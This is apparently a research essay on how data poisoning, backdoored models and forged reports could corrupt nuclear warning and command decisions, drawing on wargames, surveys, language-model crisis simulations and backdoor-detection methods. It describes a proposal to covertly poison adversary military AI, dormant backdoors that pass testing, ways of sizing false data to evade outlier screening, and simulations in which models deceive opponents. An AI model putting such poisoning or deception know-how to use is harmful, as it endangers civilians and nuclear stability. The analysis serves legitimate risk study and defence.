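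Defense One describes much more traditional training. In an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side's AI-assisted targeting led it to fire at the decoys. This revealed the positions of its artillery, and it lost more than half of its firing units. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment practised telling real targets from fake ones. Chinese companies sell full-size inflatable decoys of radar vehicles and equipment that generates false targets.

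The PLA has therefore practised deceiving sensors and the software behind them, at least in exercises. The public evidence on data poisoning consists of articles and studies, with no demonstration against a foreign system. None of this material concerns nuclear warning. PLA Daily has also warned that the PLA's own commanders may come to depend on AI and amplify the biases in its training data, and it recommends exercises in which officers practise overruling bad advice.

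Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 public PLA procurement requests for AI-related products and services from 2023 and 2024. Some were for tools to make and detect deepfakes. Others were for decision support systems that would use news, social media and business data to predict political tensions and social unrest.

These requests do not show what the PLA has put into service. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The collection also excludes anything classified. But a forecasting system built on public data would expose China, too, to the kind of false text that the Pravda network publishes. Like RYAN, it would turn many doubtful signs into an estimate for senior leaders.

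Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in deception against China's improving surveillance. They also warn that relying on AI to interpret world events could make escalation harder to control. The two points are in tension because decoys meant to protect American ships from targeting could also distort China's estimate of what the United States is about to do.

The most explicit public proposal to use data poisoning is the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). In it, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia, including in peacetime. His legal argument rests on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government openly acknowledging its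 role. Conti argues that poisoning an opponent's reconnaissance, targeting or command-and-control software meets this definition. The president must approve any covert action in a formal finding and notify Congress.

Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind such operations in peacetime, but recommends applying its principles anyway. For example, planners should make a poisoned model fail only in clearly defined military situations, to reduce the risk to civilians. Conti also concedes that corrupted data might only make errors more likely, that opponents could retaliate in kind, and that they could blame the United States if their corrupted system killed civilians. American forces would be especially vulnerable to retaliation because they use so much open-source, commercial and foreign data.

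The essay is Conti's personal view, not government policy. No public evidence shows that any American agency has adopted the idea, though a covert programme would not be made public.

Conti's essay counts a higher risk of "operational miscalculation" by the opponent among the benefits, but does not discuss nuclear forces. Such a miscalculation may help in a conventional battle, but if the opponent's command software also serves its nuclear forces, the same miscalculation could involve nuclear weapons. Conti's safeguard for civilians could make this worse because it amounts to the dormant poisoning that Hershkovitz warns about. In a confrontation, the model's owners would have little time to find out why it had gone wrong.

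## How could a corrupted assessment change a nuclear decision?

A false report causes nuclear harm only if somebody acts on it. Corrupted information could lead a government to respond to an attack that is not happening, prepare for one that nobody is planning, miss a real one, misjudge its own forces, or stop trusting all its data.

Leaders do not launch nuclear weapons because of a computer warning alone. They wait for more evidence, discount what machines report and ask whether an attack would make political sense. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that no leader, elected or authoritarian, would surrender the most important decision of their life to a machine. These are persuasive reasons to doubt that AI itself will decide to launch. They do less to rule out harm from corrupted information, because a president who would never ask an AI system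 whether to launch may still receive a briefing that one helped to prepare. The article also accepts that AI-enabled deception and faster weapons make people more likely to start a nuclear war.

### A false sign of attack

If an attacker made a warning system report incoming missiles that do not exist, the president would have a few minutes to decide whether to launch the land-based missiles before the supposed warheads arrived.

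How much an alarm should worry the president depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand. In this invented example, the probability before any alarm that an attack is under way at a given moment (p) is 1 in 10,000. Each of two sensor systems detects 99 per cent of real attacks (d) and has a 1 in 1,000 probability of giving a false alarm when there is no attack (f).

Let m be the probability, when there is no attack, that a single manipulation sets off both systems. If both give an alarm, the probability that the attack is real is:

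P = p·d² / (p·d² + (1 − p)·(m + (1 − m)·f²))

The table shows how many alarms to expect in 100 million such moments, 10,000 of which contain a real attack:

| What the officers see | Alarms during real attacks | Alarms with no attack | Probability that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system gives an alarm | 9,900 | 99,990 | 9% |
| Both give an alarm, and their errors are independent | 9,801 | 100 | 99% |
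| Both give an alarm, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a manipulation that triggers both | 9,801 | 100,090 | 9% |

Two independent systems both give a false alarm only once in a million moments, so a second alarm is strong evidence that the first was right. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance (m) that one manipulation triggers both, the second alarm adds almost nothing to the first. To keep the probability that the warning is real (P) above 90 per cent, m would have to be below about 1 in 100,000, and nobody could measure such a small probability with any confidence.

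AI that combines the satellite and radar streams can create this shared point of failure. If separate software handles each stream, an attacker has to corrupt both in matching ways. But if one model takes in both streams and gives a single judgement, such as "attack, 97 per cent", a backdoor in that model is enough. False data is also enough if it enters after the streams have joined, as the exercise data did at NORAD in 1979.

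Fusion also has benefits. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, points out that software that compares many sensors can discard bad data from one of them and can keep providing warning when some fail. Fusion therefore protects against a corrupted sensor, but it also makes the point where the data is combined a more valuable target.

Political context affects the calculation through p. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran 2019) explains that NORAD assesses satellite and radar data against current intelligence about the world situation before it passes a warning up the chain. In quiet times p is tiny, so officers have good reason to doubt even a double alarm. In a severe crisis they might put p at 1 in 100. With m still at 1 in 1,000, the same double alarm would imply a 91 per cent chance of a real attack.

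So reading a warning in context protects a country much better in peacetime than in a crisis. An attacker who had already falsified strategic warning would also have raised the officers' estimate of p, making a later false alarm more believable. But manipulation is probably also more likely in a crisis. If m rose to 1 in 100 as well, the probability of a real attack would fall to about 50 per cent.

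Waiting is the best protection against a false alarm, because leaders would soon see whether any warheads arrived, but it becomes harder as warning times shrink. An AI Frontiers article says that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could leave leaders with less than ten minutes, and that people under such pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. An Irregular Warfare Center essay argues that current trends in military AI are eroding the pause between alert and action that gave Stanislav Petrov time to doubt a Soviet satellite warning in 1983. Even so, a country with submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack, so a false alarm would lead to a launch only if its leaders chose not to wait.

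### A false sign of preparation

Suppose country A's intelligence software wrongly reports that country B has sent six mobile missile launchers out of their garrison. As a precaution, A disperses its bombers and sends more submarines to sea. B sees these movements and knows it did nothing to provoke them. B may conclude that A is preparing to strike, and may then send its launchers into the countryside to protect them.

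A's satellites now photograph real launchers away from their garrison. The false report has come true, so checking it again would seem to confirm it. Even if A's analysts later discovered the forgery, both countries' forces would still be on alert, and each government would have genuine evidence of the other's preparations.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, writes in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that a state whose assessments suggest that a nuclear attack is imminent may see a pre-emptive strike on the opponent's nuclear forces as its best option. If a false report led to that assessment, the strike would still be a deliberate choice.

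After a corrupted readiness assessment, a government may have days to look for other evidence or telephone the other side, so its leaders can wait more easily than they could after a false warning of attack. But they may also be less inclined to wait, because they need much less certainty to order an alert than to order a launch. Sending out submarines on a 10 per cent suspicion can seem prudent, and so can each later step.

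Restraint by one side can break the cycle. During Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots saw signs that some Soviet units had gone on higher alert, but he recommended no increase in American readiness. Sankaran quotes a later government review that called this "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because Perroots had acted on instinct without knowing how tense the political situation had become. The case supports the view that people discount alarming signs, but it is weaker evidence that they do so for good reasons.

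### A hidden real attack

An attacker could also try to hide a real attack, for example by poisoning a track filter so that it removes real missiles. The closest reported precedent comes from conventional war. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Futter, 2016) describes reports that Israel used a program called Suter to get into Syria's air defence network in 2007. Non-stealth Israeli jets then bombed a suspected nuclear site undetected. How Suter worked remains unclear, and nothing suggests that it involved a learned model.

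Silence from the sensors is normally strong evidence that no attack is under way. In the example of the two alarms, if neither system reports an attack, the probability of one falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100 million. This assumes that the sensors miss attacks only by chance. If an opponent would attack only after disabling both systems, the systems would be silent whether or not missiles were on their way, so the probability would stay at 1 in 10,000.

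Caution helps the attacker in this case, because a crew that has learned to distrust its software may dismiss the one real track that gets through. Sankaran proposes training an algorithm on past false alarms to look for evidence that a new warning is false. That could help officers in Petrov's position, but someone who poisoned the algorithm could use it to convince them that a true warning is false.

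An attacker that hid its launch would still face retaliation by submarines. A country that relies on a few land-based missiles instead would be in much greater danger. The attacker might also overestimate how well the deception would work. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a wargame study by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), found that overconfidence in cyber weapons encouraged more aggressive campaigns against an opponent's nuclear forces.

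### A false belief about one's own forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on both sides knowing roughly what would happen in a war. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that nuclear weapons make this unusually easy. A state can show its missiles to an opponent without losing much, because the opponent has no reliable defence against them. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square for that reason. When both sides expect the same disastrous result, they have a strong incentive to compromise.

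Cyber operations usually stop working once the victim finds out, so attackers have reason to keep them secret. Suppose state B has 20 nuclear missiles and believes that 18 would work. State A has secretly sabotaged B's command network and expects to stop all but two. In a crisis, B stands firm because it thinks A would never risk 18 nuclear explosions. A also stands firm, because it expects to face only two missiles and hopes to intercept them.

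A could avoid the clash by telling B the truth, but B would then repair its network and A would lose the advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. It leaves the two governments with different beliefs about the balance of power, and B has no way of knowing that its belief is wrong. A small country under B's protection might make matters worse by taking risks that it would avoid if it knew how little protection it had.

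Gartzke and Lindsay set out what they expect in a crisis, depending on whether the sabotage is real and what the target discovers:

| What the target believes | No real sabotage | Real sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| It has found nothing wrong | Deterrence holds | The two sides disagree about the balance of power, and war becomes more likely |
| It has found sabotage that it cannot repair | The opponent can bluff, or the target may use its weapons for fear of losing them | The opponent can force concessions, or the target may use its weapons for fear of losing them |
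| It has found sabotage and repaired it | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

Their analysis covers sabotage of nuclear command in general and does not depend on AI. A poisoned maintenance model could help hide the sabotage by continuing to report disabled missiles as ready. The danger arises when A knows that B's records are wrong and B does not. If B's missiles have broken down and neither government knows it, both hold the same mistaken belief, and deterrence may work as before.

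Making B believe that its forces are failing would be a bluff. Writers on nuclear risk often worry that a government in that position would launch before it lost the ability to. Gartzke and Lindsay think this is possible but point out that bad news about its own strength also gives a government reason to make concessions. They consider a compromise that B has not detected more dangerous. In 2019, Lindsay ranked it the most dangerous of 21 ways cyber operations could cause nuclear escalation, because it alone could lead perfectly rational leaders to war.

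Waiting does little to help B here, because its leaders have received no alarm to doubt, only the usual reports that everything works. Physical inspections and launch tests might reveal the problem, though probably not during a crisis. But the sabotage would be extremely difficult, as Lindsay stresses, and Gartzke and Lindsay think it would add only slightly to an already very small risk of nuclear war. They expect it to matter most between unequal opponents, such as the United States and North Korea, since a strong cyber power is more likely to succeed against a weak one.

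### Distrust of all data

Schneider argues that the most dangerous cyberattacks for nuclear escalation are those that undermine trust in data. The argument starts with how the networks are built. For most of the nuclear age, a few satellites provided warning of missile launches, and they rarely served conventional missions. Modern states have many more sensors, but these send their data to a small number of processing centres, or hubs. An attacker gains little by corrupting one sensor among many, but corrupting a hub could affect all the data that passes through it.

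According to Schneider, the risk depends on how the network is designed. Large hubs that serve only nuclear forces make deliberate escalation more likely, because an attacker can be fairly sure what a strike would disable and may be tempted to strike first. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, an attack meant to win a conventional battle could damage the nuclear system, and the victim might escalate in response. Networks with many small, shared nodes are hard to disable but so complicated that accidents become more likely. The safest design has many small nodes used only for nuclear forces, but it is the most expensive and least efficient.

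Shutting down a hub would be difficult, and its staff would normally have backups such as generators. Schneider thinks attackers are more likely to succeed by altering data. People who use a complicated algorithm may not understand how it reached its results. If they discover that someone has altered a few inputs, they cannot easily tell which results are still sound, so they may distrust them all. Futter cites an estimate by two cybersecurity specialists that only a small percentage of attacks would have to succeed to create such doubts.

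A government that feared for its warning and communications systems might put its forces on alert and authorise field commanders to launch without further orders, a practice known as predelegation. Schneider argues that in those conditions even a minor fault in a weapon or command system could lead to accidental nuclear use.

This argument comes from network theory and has not been tested directly. Schneider also acknowledges evidence that people are, if anything, too cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyberattack. The two-alarm calculation suggests that caution is justified. An officer who knows about the 1 in 1,000 chance of manipulation should treat a double alarm as 9 per cent likely to be real, which is a strong reason not to launch. Lindsay likewise observes that confusion could just as well lead leaders to back down, so explaining why it would lead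 to escalation requires further assumptions.

Distrust of the data makes a launch on a false alarm less likely, because a president who doubts the data can wait. The larger danger is that a government will compensate with predelegation, which gives the launch decision in advance to officers who may have less information and no contact with the capital.

### Could a third party provoke a war?

Strategists call a war "catalytic" when an outsider deliberately sets it off between two other states. During the Cold War, they feared that a small nuclear power might draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a nuclear exchange. That never happened, but the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* argues that AI and cyber operations are making catalytic war more plausible.

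The article describes three invented scenarios. In one, an attacker deceives two rival states at once, so that each blames the other. In another, someone floods social media and open mapping platforms with fake satellite images showing one state's mobile launchers on the move. In the third, hackers make a fake video of generals planning a first strike and leak it into the rival's AI-assisted intelligence system. Each scenario ends with a pre-emptive attack.

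False information has already prompted a senior official to invoke nuclear weapons in public. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Without checking the report, Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. There is no sign that Pakistan changed the readiness of its forces.

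The scenarios give little detail about what would have to happen between a false report and a nuclear strike. The launchers' owner could deny the story through diplomatic channels, as the article notes, and the rival could check its own satellite images. An outsider would find it very hard to forge those images too, and would need a reason to want a nuclear war.

A third party could more easily contribute to an existing crisis. For example, after a terrorist attack in India, a fake video of Pakistani launchers might make Indian officials somewhat more likely to expect the worst. In the two-alarm calculation, this would raise p. The video would not cause a war unless other evidence seemed to support it, but it would make an accidental false alarm that week more dangerous than usual.

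### Why would anyone want to cause a false alarm?

A state that made its opponent believe it was under nuclear attack would invite retaliation against itself. This is the best reason to doubt that a nuclear power would deliberately fake signs of an attack, but it is a weaker reason to doubt the other kinds of deception.

An attacker planning a real strike would want to hide it or prevent retaliation. Gartzke and Lindsay describe Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme known mainly from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It reportedly included plans to use computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay think the programme was meant to support a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces.

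Such an attacker might first cause false alarms to teach the defenders to ignore warnings, but one of those alarms could provoke the retaliation the attacker hoped to avoid. A state that wanted concessions could instead hint that it had compromised its opponent's forces, whether or not it had.

A false alarm could also be an accident, such as a side effect of false tracks meant only for conventional air defences. Spies may enter a warning network just to learn how it works, but a mistake in their software could disrupt the network. Lindsay points out that the victim may not be able to tell reconnaissance from preparation for an attack, because both use the same methods of entry. The intruder might only have wanted to confirm that the other side's deterrent worked, which would normally make war less likely. But if the victim discovered the intrusion during a crisis, it would have reason to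 assume that the intruder was preparing an attack.

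## How do people respond when warning or command systems may be compromised?

Theories of escalation give reasons to expect either panic or caution from leaders who suspect an intruder in their warning or command systems. No government is publicly known to have faced that suspicion in a nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes from wargames, exercises and survey experiments.

### A wargame with 580 players

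*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, describes the largest test, a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. They played at sites including military colleges, universities and an American nuclear weapons laboratory. About 71 per cent were American and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In the first scenario, an equally strong nuclear neighbour had seized a disputed region. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and was considering using them first. The teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, and the players explained their choices in surveys. Nobody played the neighbour, so every team faced the same situation.

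The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber "exploit" for attacking the neighbour's nuclear command network. Another learned that the neighbour had an exploit against them. A third had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a fourth had neither. The briefing said an exploit would probably work and would stop the other side from launching nuclear weapons, but that nobody knew for how long.

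| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The percentages for the second scenario each represent only a few teams. If the groups were roughly equal in size, 21 per cent is about six teams and 11 per cent about three, so the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. The difference between teams with an exploit and teams without one is more convincing.

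Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer attribute that contrast to overconfidence. The briefing described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust their own exploit and play down the neighbour's. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that had only the exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that were also vulnerable. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack on its command network. Many players considered a cyberattack less escalatory than other options because it was covert.

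Vulnerability mostly had the opposite effect. In the teams with only the vulnerability, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. These teams were also the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario.

But some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by delegating launch authority to lower-level commanders or planning to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order as a deterrent. Under such an order, a commander who mistook a technical fault for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war. This supports Schneider's concern about predelegation,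 although the game could not show whether a real cabinet would do the same.

In an interview with The Record, wargames director Jackie Schneider suggests that cyberattacks rarely provoke a violent response because people have to work out what happened and whether anyone intended it, which gives them some emotional distance from the attack. Schneider calls this a hunch. In the wargames, cyber and nuclear experts responded to the crises in much the same way, so the small number of nuclear specialists is less of a problem.

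The wargame is only indirect evidence about data poisoning, because the exploit disabled launches and did not falsify data. The vulnerable teams knew about the threat and had accurate information about everything else. If someone had poisoned their intelligence software, they might have believed that the neighbour was about to attack, with no reason to doubt it. Even if people show restraint when they think their weapons may not work, we can't infer how they would respond to a convincing false warning.

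The exploit was also probably more powerful than a real one would be. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer deliberately chose a worst case, and accept that such an attack is unlikely to work unless the target's command network is highly centralised. An attacker who had poisoned a model would have much less reason for confidence, because the effects are so hard to observe. But the players trusted an exploit that nobody had given them, which suggests that a government might rely on one even without good reason for confidence.

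### An exercise that included attacks on decision support

A smaller exercise dealt more directly with corrupted data. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a table-top exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, ran as part of a project for the State Department. The project brought together senior American officials and AI researchers. In the exercise, participants advised the leader of a fictional country during a crisis involving four states.

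The exercise added AI to nuclear command in stages. Players first considered whether to adopt it, and then how to respond when an adversary matched or overtook them. The exercise then introduced software that fused several streams of data, followed by a decision support system that used the fused data. The following round simulated attacks on that system. In the last round, players considered software that helped to choose targets.

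Players repeatedly asked how they could know that nobody had poisoned their data. They worried most when they had to rely on a single system that fused several data streams, which also weakens independent confirmation. They also feared that doubts about a system would cause leaders to distrust it when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

The players trusted human sources more than machines. Some pointed out that leaders have learned how much to doubt a human intelligence report but have no such experience with an algorithm. Others replied that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. This objection is fair, because KGB officers reported signs of an attack that they did not themselves believe in.

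Some players wanted to go back to the last data they trusted if they suspected a breach, though they were unsure whether this was technically possible. Doing so would require knowing when the corruption began. In the earlier example, where an attacker lowered a missile count by one a week, a headquarters that went back only a month would still have false data. Going back further would also discard genuine changes. In a crisis, data from before the breach might show an opponent's launchers still in their garrison after they had left.

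Despite these fears, players were willing to leave the AI systems on during the crisis. Some wanted to compare the output with events to learn how accurate it was, but were not comfortable acting on it. The technical participants thought it safer to treat the output as a hypothesis for people to check than to use it to confirm what people already suspected. Reactions also depended on the task. An algorithm for reducing casualties caused little concern, but one that estimated the risk of escalation was much more controversial.

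This was a small, qualitative exercise without a comparison group, so it cannot show how common these reactions would be. Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different without the AI researchers, who knew which technical questions to ask. The policymakers tended to distrust systems that were hard to understand, whether or not they were technically realistic. A real cabinet might have the same unease but no one in the room who could tell it which doubts were justified.

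### Do people trust automated advice too much?

People may rely too much on a machine's advice, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject advice they should trust, which is called algorithm aversion. Both errors have contributed to deaths in conventional military operations. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the usual practice of relying on the automated settings made matters worse. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

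Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, used advice in a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether the adviser had finished testing and training.

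Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more discerning. But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. These percentages therefore measure how much people relied on AI, and only partly whether they relied on it too much.

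Self-confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Participants who got every practice question wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right. Someone reading an unfamiliar nuclear warning might be more like the first group, since nobody can practise on real attacks.

In a later experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in 2025 and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates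 were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, compared with 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures probably exaggerate the distrust. The researchers say they looked for advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But the analysis covers 516 rounds, and 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would have received advice only about 520 times in total. The analysis therefore seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it.

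The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers said that the human or AI adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they said testing was still under way. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is usually sensible, but a model with a backdoor can pass extensive tests, so an officer who asked about testing could be falsely reassured. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A backdoored model could encourage the same over-reliance.

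Neither experiment tested what happens when a machine gives no warning. Operators may fail to act because the system has not alerted them, which is the error someone hiding a real attack would want. Identifying an aircraft in a survey also has none of the consequences of a nuclear decision, and the cadets had not yet served as officers.

### Why the exercise and the experiments differ

Players in the table-top exercise distrusted AI, whereas many people in the survey experiments followed its advice even when it was wrong. This may be mainly because the players had a reason to be suspicious. The exercise included attacks on the decision support system, and the players had time to discuss them with AI specialists. The survey participants had a few seconds to look at each aircraft, and the researchers never suggested that someone might have sabotaged the algorithm.

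Both reactions could therefore occur in the same crisis. Officers might rely too much on a poisoned model while it seemed to be working, then reject accurate information from other systems after they discovered the attack. The experiments do not show this sequence, because none followed the same people before and after they learned of a breach.

Rank may also affect how people respond. A head of state may prefer human sources, as the players in the exercise did, but such a source may be an analyst who has accepted a model's false output. The leader would then hear it from a trusted person and might not know that AI was involved.

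### Crisis simulations with language models

Researchers have also had language models play national leaders or their advisers. This is much cheaper than assembling hundreds of officials, and it shows what a model might recommend if a government used one to support decisions.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played groups of eight fictional nations. The simulations began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when they escalated.

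Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models lead opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. The models tried to deceive each other by signalling actions they did not intend to take. Claude Sonnet 4 was patient and shrewd when a crisis had no fixed end, but was vulnerable to nuclear gambles driven by a deadline. Tests without a time limit may therefore be a poor guide to how useful a model's advice would be to a leader with ten minutes to decide. The models faced dishonest opponents, which is different from receiving corrupted reports from their own sensors.

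How a question is asked can also change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models the same crisis history and varied only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models about 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and asked each question five times. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of the answers on escalation recommended threatening or, rarely, using nuclear weapons. The average was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

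In one test, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. This increased the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about 4 points for two others, but had no significant effect on the remaining five. An attacker who could insert such sentences into a briefing might therefore influence some models without changing any facts about the opponent's forces. The models also gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so an official who saw one unexpected recommendation could not easily tell whether someone had tampered with the input.

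The closest test of falsified reports concerns conventional war. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, gave nine models 136 tactical problems based on conflicts since 1945. They replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the tactical data with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. With 40 per cent replaced, the best model's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three language models scored the decisions using checklists written by military law experts.

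Li and colleagues randomly chose which data to replace. A capable attacker would make the false reports agree with each other, as in the example of the two missile bases. A model might do worse against such an attack because there would be no contradiction to investigate. However, an attacker could rarely alter 40 per cent of the reports reaching a headquarters.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a nuclear crisis simulation, with people or language models, in which researchers secretly falsified the warning or readiness information that players received. Researchers could run such an experiment with existing methods.

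Suppose every team receives a report that six of an opponent's mobile launchers have left their garrison. For half the teams the report is true, and for the other half it is false. The wording is identical, so a team can find out which only by asking for more evidence, such as a new satellite image or a call to the other government. The researchers also warn half the teams in each group that someone may have tampered with their data. The four combinations would answer different questions:

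| | The launchers have left | The report is false |
|---|---|---|
| No warning of tampering | How do teams respond to a real threat? | Do they check the report, or raise their own alert because of it? |
| Warning of tampering | Does suspicion make them dismiss a real threat? | Does suspicion prevent a needless alert, or lead them to delegate launch authority? |

The researchers could record whether each team raised its nuclear alert, delegated authority or launched, and how long it spent looking for confirmation. They could also vary whether the report came from an analyst or an AI summary, to test whether the preference for human sources affects what people do as well as what they say.

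The number of players needed is one obstacle to testing this. Suppose 10 per cent of teams would raise their alert level if they suspected tampering and checked a false report, and 25 per cent would do so if they had no warning of tampering. Researchers would need about 100 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. With four groups and five players per team, the experiment would require about 2,000 people, more than three times as many as the 580-player wargame.

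Language models could play a first version of a wargame thousands of times, which would help researchers choose the most informative scenarios, but they could not replace the human players. Schneider told The Record that models may imitate most human responses in a wargame and still occasionally use nuclear weapons early in a conflict. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together. For example, a human team could ask a language model for briefings after researchers had planted a false port report in the files it searches. The most informative players would be officers who staff real warning centres, but their governments might classify the results.

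## Can the corruption be detected in time?

Defenders can look for corruption in the training data, in the finished model, and in the reports the model receives and the answers it gives once it is in use. They can spend weeks checking the data and the model, but may have only minutes to check a live warning. Existing tests find many simple backdoors before a model enters service, but they do much worse against an attacker who has planned for them. Testing the model also cannot expose a forged report.

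### Screening the training data

The simplest screening looks for outliers. Suppose the genuine routine observations in the missile-base example average 2, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 1.5. The developers discard any "routine" observation more than three standard deviations above the average. With clean data, the cutoff would be 6.5. But the attacker's ten false observations, each with a score of 12, raise the average to 3 and the standard deviation to about 3.3. The cutoff rises to about 13, so the screening misses all ten false observations.

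Statisticians avoid this problem by using the median and the typical distance from it, which a few extreme values barely change. The cutoff is then about 7, and the developers catch all ten false observations. An attacker who expects this can still move the classifier's threshold as far by using scores of 6, but needs 30 false observations instead of ten. Screening can also remove real data. Real launch preparations average 8, so a filter that ignored the labels would throw most of them away.

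For text, developers also look for duplicates. Software breaks each document into short overlapping strings of words and flags documents that share most of them. This would catch 250 copies of one page, but probably not 250 different pages that share only a trigger phrase, like those Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues made their poison even harder to spot by describing the behaviour they wanted in ordinary prose, whereas earlier attackers had planted sample conversations in which a model carried it out. In most of their tests, the descriptions survived later training on clean data better than the sample conversations did.

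Two well-known methods use a model trained on the suspect data to separate poisoned examples from genuine ones. For each example, the developers record the numbers that one of the model's last layers produces. If the model classifies a poisoned example by its trigger, these numbers should differ from those for genuine examples with the same label.

Tran, Li and Madry introduced one of these methods, called spectral signatures, in 2018. Let r<sub>i</sub> be the list of numbers for example i, and let r̄ be the average for all examples with the same label. The method finds the direction v along which the examples spread out most, and gives each example a score:

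score of example i = (v · (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄))²

The developers discard the examples with the highest scores and retrain the model. Tran and colleagues discard 1.5 times as many as they think the attacker could have added. If they allow for 100 false examples, they remove 150, at least 50 of which must be genuine. In most of their tests on small colour images, this removed all or nearly all of the false examples.

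The other method, activation clustering, splits the examples with each label into two groups according to the activity they produce inside the model. A group that is small and clearly separate from the other is suspicious. Researchers at IBM proposed the method in 2018. In a set of handwritten digits, they identified almost every poisoned image and wrongly flagged very few clean ones.

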